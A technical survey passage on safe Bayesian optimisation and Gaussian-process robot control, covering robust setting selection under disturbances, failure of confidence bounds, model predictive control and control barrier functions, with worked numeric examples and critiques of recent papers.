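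| Gain | Performance | Worst within 0.5 | Fragility | Critical radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0.25 |
| 2.58 | 6 | 6 | 3.40 | 1.75 |
| 1.75 | 6 | 6 | 2.86 | 0.92 |

Gain 2.58 has the largest critical radius because it is in the middle of the region that meets the target. Gain 1.75 has the lowest fragility because it is further from the disaster at gain 7, which only a very large disturbance could reach. Saday and colleagues also define a family of measures between critical radius and fragility, for users who care mostly about small disturbances but don't want to ignore large ones.

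A target is easier to explain to a clinician or a plant manager than a disturbance radius, but the result can be just as sensitive to the choice of target. With a target of 6, the recommended gain is 2.5, which has the largest critical radius, 1.5. With a target of 6.1, the plateau no longer meets the target, so the recommended gain jumps to 5.82, near the peak, and the critical radius drops to 0.38.

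Two algorithms search for these settings when f is unknown. AdveRS-1 computes each setting's fragility from the upper confidence limits and tries the setting with the lowest value. AdveRS-2 computes each setting's critical radius from the same limits and tries the setting with the largest radius. A disturbance then moves the setting, and the algorithm must receive both the disturbed setting and its measured performance. A machine that can't measure the gain it actually applied doesn't meet this requirement.

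The guarantees limit the total shortfall below the target over N trials. For AdveRS-1,

total shortfall ≤ 4β√(Nγ) + B × (sum of the disturbance sizes),

where β is the multiplier in the confidence bounds, γ is the maximum information gain and B is the limit on the RKHS norm. For the squared exponential kernel, the first term grows roughly as √N, so its contribution per trial shrinks towards zero. The second term does not shrink, and no algorithm can avoid it in general. If f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target is 1, an attacker who always subtracts 0.1 causes a shortfall of at least 0.1 every time.

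AdveRS-2 avoids the second term if no disturbance exceeds the largest critical radius of any setting. An engineer can't check this condition beforehand without knowing both f and the attacker's strength, and the method is meant for cases where both are unknown. Both bounds also apply to totals across trials, so a single trial could still fall far enough below the target to wreck the machine.

Two details of the paper need correcting. The AdveRS-1 bound measures disturbances by the kernel distance, and the printed formula for that distance lacks a square root. The second error is in a corollary about what can be proved from the data so far. The corollary takes the largest critical radius of any setting under the lower confidence limits and assigns it to the setting the algorithm is currently trying, which may be a different one. A sound certificate for a setting uses the lower confidence limits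 around that setting.

The experiments compared both algorithms with StableOpt, which was run with a correct radius, one that was too small and one that was too large. On a synthetic function with disturbances of 0.5, AdveRS-2 eventually met the target consistently, while StableOpt kept missing it when its radius was wrong. With disturbances of 1.5, the target was unattainable, and every method's total shortfall grew in proportion to the number of trials.

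In a second test, the algorithms chose insulin doses in a diabetes simulator, where the patient's announced carbohydrate intake differed from the true intake by a random amount. The standard deviation of this error was about the carbohydrate content of two slices of bread. StableOpt did best when its radius equalled that standard deviation, but both new algorithms beat it at other radii. In a third test, on tuning a simulated pendulum controller, AdveRS-2 beat StableOpt even when StableOpt was given the size of the disturbance.

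The pendulum result provides little evidence about safety on hardware. Saday and colleagues clipped the standardised performance at −2, so even a controller that failed completely scored no lower. They also chose the GP's hyperparameters using 400 samples taken before the 250 trials began. On a real machine, those samples would have made up most of the experiments, and nothing would have prevented unsafe ones.

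### Choosing what to measure

The methods so far combine searching and measuring. In medicine and experimental science, the decision often comes later, and the immediate task is to choose the most helpful extra data. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, published in July 2026, addresses this task when the later decision is between a few options, such as treatments, and some of the patient's variables may differ from their recorded values by up to a set amount.

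The robust decision is the option with the best worst case over those variables. Since the outcomes are uncertain, the GP gives each option a probability of being the robust decision. From a pool of cases whose outcomes are unknown, the AR-DEIG method selects the one expected to reduce the entropy of these probabilities most. Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely. With two options, it is 0.693 at 50% each and 0.325 at 90% and 10%, so a query sure to turn an even split into a 90–10 split, whichever option it favoured, would reduce entropy by 0.368.

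In the controller example, suppose the choice is between gains of 2.5 and 6, with errors of up to 0.5. An ordinary criterion compares how the gains perform when applied exactly, so another measurement at 6 is useful. For the robust decision, the value at 6.5 matters more because it determines the worst case. Measuring at 6.5 would be dangerous on a live machine, but it is harmless in the paper's setting, where the treatment has already happened and someone only has to look up the result.

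In a one-dimensional test with three options, AR-DEIG led to better average and worst-case outcomes under disturbance than five other query rules. The closest alternative, which uses the same entropy idea but ignores disturbances, was more accurate on undisturbed cases but changed its preferred option more often as data arrived. On records of osteoarthritis patients, where the options were follow-up times, AR-DEIG matched or beat the other rules at moderate disturbance sizes and got worse at a very large one.

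Someone still has to specify which variables may shift and by how much. In the one-dimensional test, planning for disturbances of 0.3 or 0.5 worked best when the actual disturbances were 0.3, so a moderate overestimate did little harm. The paper gives no guarantee on how many queries the method needs.

| Method | What it must know in advance | Are the trials safe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt | A safe starting setting, the threshold, L, B and the noise level | Yes, if the machine applies settings exactly |
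| StableOpt | The disturbance size, B and the noise level | No |
| AdveRS-1 and AdveRS-2 | An achievable target, B and the noise level | No |
| AR-DEIG | Which variables can shift and by how much, and a pool of cases to query | It runs no trials of its own |

### When the confidence bounds are too narrow

Every guarantee in this table assumes that the true function stays within the confidence limits. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that all the SafeOpt implementations they know of replaced the theoretical multiplier with a guess, such as 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function with an RKHS norm of 10 and counted the runs with an unsafe trial.

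| Confidence bounds | Runs with an unsafe trial |
| --- | --- |
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Theoretical multiplier, norm wrongly assumed to be 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Theoretical multiplier, correct norm | 0 |

The last two rows used an allowed failure rate of 1%, or about 100 runs. With the wrong norm, the actual rate was 13%.

The robust methods have the same weakness. If the lower limits in the controller example were 1 too high, an engineer would calculate a critical radius of 2 instead of 1.75 for the target of 5, and a disturbance of size 2 could reduce performance to 4.

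*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety in practice of safe Bayesian optimization algorithms that depend on a bound on the RKHS norm. Instead of guessing the norm, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates it from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, though any such proof must assume something about which functions are typical. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) constructs the bounds differently and proves safety for each iteration separately, so the risks add up over a run.

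Fiedler and colleagues propose taking the GP out of the safety decision altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, adds a setting x' to the safe set only if

y − E − L|x − x'| ≥ h,

where y is the reading from a trial at x and E is a hard limit on the measurement noise. The GP only decides which safe setting to try next, so a poor model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty. The price is that SafeOpt's proof of finding the best reachable setting no longer applies, although LoSBO searched well in their experiments.

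This rule is also easy to extend to imprecise execution. If the machine applies each gain to within r, the trial at x and a later one at x' could be up to 2r further apart than intended, so the condition becomes

y − E − L(|x − x'| + 2r) ≥ h.

On the plateau, with E = 0.1, the original rule lets the safe set grow by 0.195 at a time, while the extended rule with r = 0.05 lets it grow by 0.095. The extended rule also stops before the dip, so it never reaches the peak, even though a gain of 6 would keep performance at 9 or better under errors that small. With r = 0.5, it can't certify even the plateau, because a slope of 20 would allow performance to collapse within the machine's error.

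Engineers can usually relate a slope limit to the physics of a machine more easily than they can an RKHS norm, but the limit is still an assumption. Estimating it from trials is risky because the steepest part of the function may be in the unsafe region. In the example, an engineer who had explored only up to the peak would have seen no slope steeper than 7. Using L = 7 and a reading of 10 at gain 6, the engineer would certify every gain up to 7 as safe, but performance at gain 7 is −10.

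## Using uncertainty bounds in robot control

A robot controller has to choose a new command many times a second, whereas an optimiser can use a whole trial to test one setting. Each command depends on imperfect sensor measurements of the robot's state, and a bad command can take the robot into a state it has never visited. Uniform error bounds suit this problem because they also cover unvisited states.

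### Learning what the physics leaves out

A controller predicts the next state x⁺ from the current state x and the command u. The usual model has a known part F, which comes from physics, and a learned part g:

x⁺ = F(x, u) + g(x, u).

The GP learns g, which covers effects such as friction and wind. Each training output is the measured next state minus F's prediction, as in Jagdt and colleagues' set-up. An engineer who already knows a robot's mass and geometry therefore needs data only for the effects these don't explain.

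The posterior mean makes the prediction more accurate, and the uncertainty determines how close to a limit the robot may go.

For example, a robot on a rail might have to keep its position p at or below 1.0. In each time step, it moves by the command u plus an unknown drift g(p), so its next position is p⁺ = p + u + g(p).

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of commands over a short horizon, such as the next 20 steps, by minimising an objective function subject to constraints. The robot carries out only the first command, then the controller takes a new measurement and plans again.

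A controller uses an error bound to tighten its constraints. Suppose the robot is at 0.80 and its position must not exceed 1.00. If the command is 0.10 and the mean drift is zero, the predicted position is 0.90. With an error bound η of 0.05, the true position is at most 0.95. The controller can therefore command at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 without the bound. Random disturbances to the motion need a separate margin, since η covers only the error in the model.

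A chance constraint sets the margin from the predicted distribution instead. With a 1% limit on violations, the margin is 2.33 standard deviations. If the posterior standard deviation of the drift is 0.02 and random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.01, their combined standard deviation is 0.022 and the margin is 0.052.

The two margins are almost equal in this example, but they give different guarantees. Scampicchio and colleagues describe robust MPC as planning for the worst case of a bounded disturbance, which can be overly conservative. They describe stochastic MPC as using chance constraints, which also work with unbounded noise. A chance constraint usually limits the risk at each step separately. If violations were independent, a 1% risk per step would give a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 steps. A uniform error bound has one failure probability for all states,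 however many steps the robot takes. That probability relies on a correct bound on the RKHS norm, while the chance constraint relies on the GP prior.

### When the state reading is wrong

So far the robot was at exactly 0.80. Suppose instead that the sensor reads 0.80 with an error of up to 0.03. The true position is then somewhere in T = [0.77, 0.83], and the command has to be safe for all of it:

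max over x in T of [μ(x, u) + η(x, u)] ≤ 1.0,

where μ is the mean prediction of the next position, including the known part.

The predicted mean is 0.90 at the measured state and at most 0.93 over T. If the error bound is at most 0.05 throughout T, the worst case is 0.98, so the controller can allow the move. With a sensor error of up to 0.09, the mean could be as high as 0.99 and the worst case 1.04, so the controller must refuse the move. Reducing the command from 0.10 to 0.06 would bring the worst case back to 1.00.

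For a curved model, the figure of 0.93 comes from the bounds on the posterior mean over a region, found earlier in the certification process. The calculation must also use the maximum of the error bound over T, rather than its value at the reading.

In this example the sensor error reaches the prediction through the known part, p + u, so the error would remain even with a perfect model of the drift. A better sensor or a filter that combines several readings would reduce it, but more training data would not.

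### Why uncertainty grows over several steps

After one step, the robot could be anywhere between the lowest value of μ − η over T and the highest value of μ + η. This interval becomes the input region for the second step, and so on. If the predicted next state changes by at most L for each unit of change in the current state, the possible deviation from the plan obeys

eₙ₊₁ ≤ L eₙ + η.

The table starts from a sensor error of 0.03 and uses η = 0.05.

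| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 10.5 |

The deviation levels off when L is below 1, because the system damps out old errors, but it grows exponentially when L is above 1, and a 20-step plan soon has no room left between the limits. In practice the deviation often grows faster than this, because a wider region includes states with less data, where η is larger.

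Planning with feedback slows the growth. Suppose L is 1.2, and the plan has each command correct 0.4 of any deviation from the planned path. This reduces L to 0.8. However, the plan must reserve part of the command range for these corrections, and each correction passes on some of the sensor error.

Replanning helps too, because each new measurement shrinks the region back to the size of the sensor error. But after a robot follows a valid plan for one step, there may be no sequence of commands that satisfies the constraints. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, the usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a suitable set of states, called a terminal set. For a vehicle, this could be the set of states in which it is stationary at a safe distance. If the next optimisation fails, the vehicle can complete the old plan and stay stopped, provided that the tightened constraints covered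 every step of that plan.

Propagating regions is slow and conservative, so a common shortcut is to describe the state at each step by a Gaussian and update only its mean and variance, but this loses the guarantee.

A Gaussian state does not stay Gaussian after passing through a curved function. Suppose the next state is x², the current state x has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and the limit is 0.5. The true probability of exceeding the limit is 1.8%. Replacing the curve with its tangent at 0 gives a probability of zero, because the tangent is flat. Using a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives 0.06%, still about thirty times too low.

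Another problem is that the model's errors at successive steps are correlated. Suppose the robot's drift on the rail has a posterior standard deviation of 0.02 per step. If the robot covers much less than a length-scale in ten steps, the drift is nearly the same at each step, so the errors add up to a standard deviation of 0.2. Treating them as independent gives 0.063. A controller set to a 1% risk using that figure would actually have a 23% risk.

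Drawing whole functions from the posterior and simulating the plan with each one avoids both mistakes. However, the result depends on the prior and is a statistical estimate, not a bound for the true system.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the multi-step plan with a condition on the present rate of change. It is a function h(x) that is positive at safe states, zero at the boundary and negative at unsafe states. The command has to satisfy

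dh/dt ≥ −c h(x),

where c is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts safe remains safe. A safety filter takes the command from an ordinary controller and replaces it with the closest one that meets this condition.

For the robot on the rail, let h = 1 − p, and let u now be a velocity. The condition becomes u + g(p) ≤ c(1 − p). With c = 2 and p = 0.90, the total velocity may be at most 0.20. If the GP predicts a drift of 0.05 with an error bound of 0.05, the filter has to allow for a drift of 0.10, so it reduces a command of 0.30 to 0.10. With a sensor error of up to 0.03, the robot could be at 0.93, where the total velocity may be at most 0.14. If the drift and its error bound are the same there, the command may be at most 0.04.

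Many robots take a force as their command, which changes the velocity first and the position only later. The barrier function must then include the velocity. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap to the car in front minus 1.8 times the speed as the barrier function in a cruise-control example, which requires a following distance of at least 1.8 seconds.

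*Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2025) presents a filter whose GP learns while the robot moves. The filter subtracts the model's error bound in the barrier condition, as in the rail example. This bound is a version of the one for noise with a hard limit. Gutierrez and Hoagg tested the filter in simulation on a pendulum and a wheeled robot, updating the command 1,000 times a second.

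The pendulum had to stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a target that came within 1% of this limit. When the GP updated both the filter and the ordinary controller, the pendulum followed the target, and the filter no longer needed to intervene once the pendulum had settled. The pendulum also stayed safe when the filter kept its error bound from before any learning, but it could not follow the target near the limits. That initial bound allowed for an unknown acceleration of about 1,005 rad/s², whereas the true value for a pendulum at rest at the limit is about 50 rad/s².

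The wheeled robot had to reach a series of goals among four round obstacles. With the initial bound, the filter intervened constantly and the robot performed poorly. Only the version that used the live model in both the filter and the ordinary controller reached its goals. A third version, which used the live model only in the filter, was also safe but did not reach them.

These simulated filters could always find a safe command because nothing limited the size of the correction. A real motor has a maximum torque, and if the error bound is wide, the necessary correction may exceed it.

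### Bounds that are too wide or too narrow

Suppose an ordinary controller keeps pushing the robot on the rail towards its limit, and the filter keeps correcting the controller. If the true drift exceeds the predicted drift by e, the robot comes to rest at p = 1 − (η − e)/c. The table uses c = 2.

| Error bound η | Actual error e | Resting position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.975 | Safe, close to the limit |
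| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.000 | Safe, exactly at the limit |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.850 | Safe, but cannot work near the limit |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.050 | Unsafe |

A wide bound may also leave the robot with no permitted command. At p = 0.95, with a predicted drift of 0.05 and a bound of 0.30, the robot would have to reverse at a speed of 0.25. If its top reversing speed is 0.10, the filter has no solution, even though the true drift may be harmless.

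Teutsch and colleagues measured how often this happens under competing error bounds. They simulated a system with one state variable, x, whose next state is x⁺ = 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), where f is unknown and the command u lies between −2.05 and 2.05. The constraint requires x⁺ to be at least 0.05x. They learned f from up to 1,000 noisy measurements and tightened the constraint by an error bound with δ = 0.001. They then tested 1,000 states spread between −2 and 2, and defined the success rate as the share for which some command satisfied the tightened constraint.

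With sub-Gaussian noise, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate. The √N bound of Fiedler and colleagues led by less than 1.1% when data were scarce, but the new bound overtook it as the amount of data grew. With 1,000 measurements, the new bound also gave the lowest control costs, close to those of a controller given the exact f.

The differences were much larger under chi-squared noise. The bound designed for such noise ended with a success rate of 71.6%. The success rate of another bound, which cuts off extreme measurements, fell to 0% after 50 measurements. The bound that uses only the noise variance and one that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2019 never produced a permitted command. Both did worse than using no data, because the benchmark's norm limit B = 1 implies that f lies between −1 and 1, and this alone gives a permitted command at 53% of the test states.

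The norm limit B is too low for the true function, f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x). This function is close to 0.98 at x = 0.157 and −0.98 at x = −0.157. These inputs are more than six length-scales apart under the benchmark's kernel, so each contributes almost independently to the norm, which must be at least 1.38. The full calculation gives about 2.4. The 99.9% guarantee therefore does not apply to this function. The comparison still shows which formulas give narrower bounds, but the success rates are too high because a correct B would widen every bound that depends on it. The mistake is not visible in these rates because they are calculated by counting permitted commands, without checking that the commands are safe.

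### Exploring when no command is certainly safe

Most safe learning methods assume that the uncertainty is always small enough for a permitted command to exist, or that a backup controller can take over. Capone and colleagues assume neither, and their method is for a robot that starts with no model of how its commands affect its motion. A GP with a zero mean then does not indicate whether braking will slow a car or speed it up. Larger commands do not help, because the uncertainty about their effect grows with their size.

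The controller uses the barrier filter whenever at least one command has a high enough lower confidence limit on dh/dt. Otherwise it applies the command with the highest upper confidence limit, which could improve safety the most. It then measures the result, updates the GP and checks again whether it can use the filter. Either the command makes the robot safer or the measurement rules out an optimistic possibility.

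In the proof, the sampling interval must be below a limit so that the robot can take all the measurements needed to find a safe command before it could reach the boundary. The printed theorem reverses this inequality and requires the interval to be longer than the limit.

The limit is very strict. Suppose the confidence multiplier is 2, the information gain is 5, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and the best command always satisfies the barrier condition by a margin of 0.1. The theorem then requires about 13,900 measurements. If h can fall by at most 1 per second and c is also 1, the sampling interval must be below about 7 microseconds.

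The simulated runs that Capone and colleagues present in detail used a measurement interval of 10 microseconds. This allowed up to 100,000 measurements a second, 100 times the rate at which Gutierrez and Hoagg updated their commands. Capone and colleagues used ten initial data points only to fit the hyperparameters. The filter had a solution again after about 6 seconds in the cruise-control run and about 2 seconds in a quadrotor run. Both systems stayed safe throughout.

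They also ran 100 simulations from different starting states at each of several sampling rates, comparing their method with random exploration. Both methods failed in some runs when sampling was slow, but the optimistic commands failed less often than random ones. The method has yet to run on a real robot, where it would need acceleration measurements at these rates and a GP fast enough to match them.

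### Better predictions instead of stronger feedback

Uncertainty also affects how strongly a controller should react to errors. A simple controller for holding a quadrotor's height applies an acceleration of −h₁ times the height error minus h₂ times the vertical velocity, where h₁ and h₂ are the gains. If the model leaves an acceleration d unexplained, the quadrotor settles d/h₁ away from the intended height. With d = 2 m/s² and h₁ = 10, the error is 0.2 metres.

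An engineer can halve this error by doubling the gain h₁ or by halving d with a better model. Doubling the gain also doubles the reaction to sensor errors, so a reading that is wrong by 0.03 metres would cause an acceleration of 0.6 m/s² instead of 0.3 m/s².

Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, prove more generally that the tracking error eventually falls below a chosen tolerance if the GP's error bound is small enough. How small it must be depends on the controller gains. They also simulated a 1 kg quadrotor for 20 seconds under drag, wind and oscillating forces, at moderate and severe disturbance levels, with the severe disturbance three times the moderate one. The tolerance at the end of the flight was 0.10 metres.

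| Controller | Final error, moderate disturbance | Final error, severe disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low gains | 0.116 m | 0.351 m |
| High gains | 0.060 m | 0.190 m |
| Gains chosen by trying a range | 0.094 m | 0.134 m |
| Low gains with GP compensation | Not reported | 0.028 m |

Under the severe disturbance, low gains met the tolerance with the GP, but no gain setting in the range did without it. In the first three seconds, the torques changed at 6.1 N·m/s with low gains and the GP, 5.7 N·m/s with low gains alone, and 8.2 N·m/s with high gains. The controller also reduced the GP's correction when the posterior standard deviation was large, which prevents it from acting on a poor prediction far from the data.

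The result depends on favourable conditions. The training data came from the same two disturbance levels, and the GP received the scale of the disturbance as an input. A real quadrotor has no sensor for that scale. The gains also came from simulator trials rather than from the error bound, so the 0.028 metres is a measurement, not a certified limit.

None of these four studies used hardware or tested the effect of errors in the measured state. Colombo and colleagues plan to include state-estimation noise in flight tests. Scampicchio and colleagues report many successful applications of GP-based MPC, but also many open theoretical questions, so good performance in those applications is not evidence that a proven bound applied.

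### Computing time

An exact GP needs about N² multiplications to compute one variance from N data points. With 1,000 points and a 20-step plan that the optimiser revises ten times, each command takes 200 million multiplications. A barrier filter needs much less computation because it evaluates the model only at the current state. Tighter bounds can take even longer to compute than the exact GP variance. The optimal bound of Lahr and colleagues is too slow for most robots even with 100 points.

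Gutierrez and Hoagg keep the amount of computation constant by using exactly 100 data points. Half cover the robot's surroundings in the state space, and half retain information about other regions. When a new measurement arrives, the nearby point with the least influence on the current prediction moves to the second group. The point in that group most correlated with the rest of the data then drops out. Updating the old matrix inverse takes on the order of 100² steps, while computing a new one would take on the order of 100³. Their hard-limit error bound remains valid when data are discarded this way.

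Jagdt and colleagues built a GP from sine and cosine waves whose size stays fixed without discarding any data. They combined the GP and its uniform error bound with MPC for safe exploration. It explored about as well as a full GP and needed less computation on large datasets.

### Many dimensions

A quadrotor has 12 state variables and 4 commands. Trying every combination of ten values for each would take 10¹⁶ measurements. The wave-based GP has the same problem.

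Physical knowledge reduces how much the GP has to learn. In Gutierrez and Hoagg's wheeled robot, only two of the five equations of motion had an unknown part, because position and direction follow from the velocities by geometry. Capone and colleagues use a kernel that assumes the effect of each command is proportional to its size, so the GP can predict the effect of a strong command from that of a weak one. Both simplifications are assumptions about the robot, and a motor that saturates, for example, violates the assumption of proportionality.

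It also helps to bound the error only where the robot will go. Colombo and colleagues suggest a tube around the planned path. Their theorem assumes that the robot stays inside the tube, but that depends on the tracking guarantee the theorem is meant to provide. To avoid this circularity, an engineer has to show that the tracking bound, including the initial transient, fits inside the tube.

### Changing dynamics

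The error bounds assume that g never changes, so a new payload or a worn bearing can make old measurements misleading. Learning online is the obvious response, but the deletion rule of Gutierrez and Hoagg considers how much a point contributes, not how old it is, so a point from before the change can remain in the model indefinitely. In the simulated quadrotor, online updates reduced the final error only from 0.028 to 0.025 metres. The original training data already covered that kind of disturbance, so the result provides little evidence of how the method would respond to a change in g.

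If an engineer knows how fast the dynamics can change, an error bound that assumes a hard limit on the noise can account for the change. Suppose g changes by at most 0.01 per second. A measurement taken ten seconds ago may then differ from the present value by up to an extra 0.1, and the engineer can add this amount to the measurement's noise limit. Old data gradually lose their influence, and the error bound widens in regions the robot has not visited recently. A sudden change, such as picking up a heavy object, requires a new model or a separate model for each load.

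Every update also creates another chance for a probabilistic bound to fail. Colombo and colleagues assume a bound that holds with the stated probability for each version of the model separately. If each version has a 1% risk of failure, 20 updates could raise the total risk to about 20%. The bounds of Teutsch and colleagues and of Jagdt and colleagues can avoid this build-up, provided the dynamics themselves stay the same.
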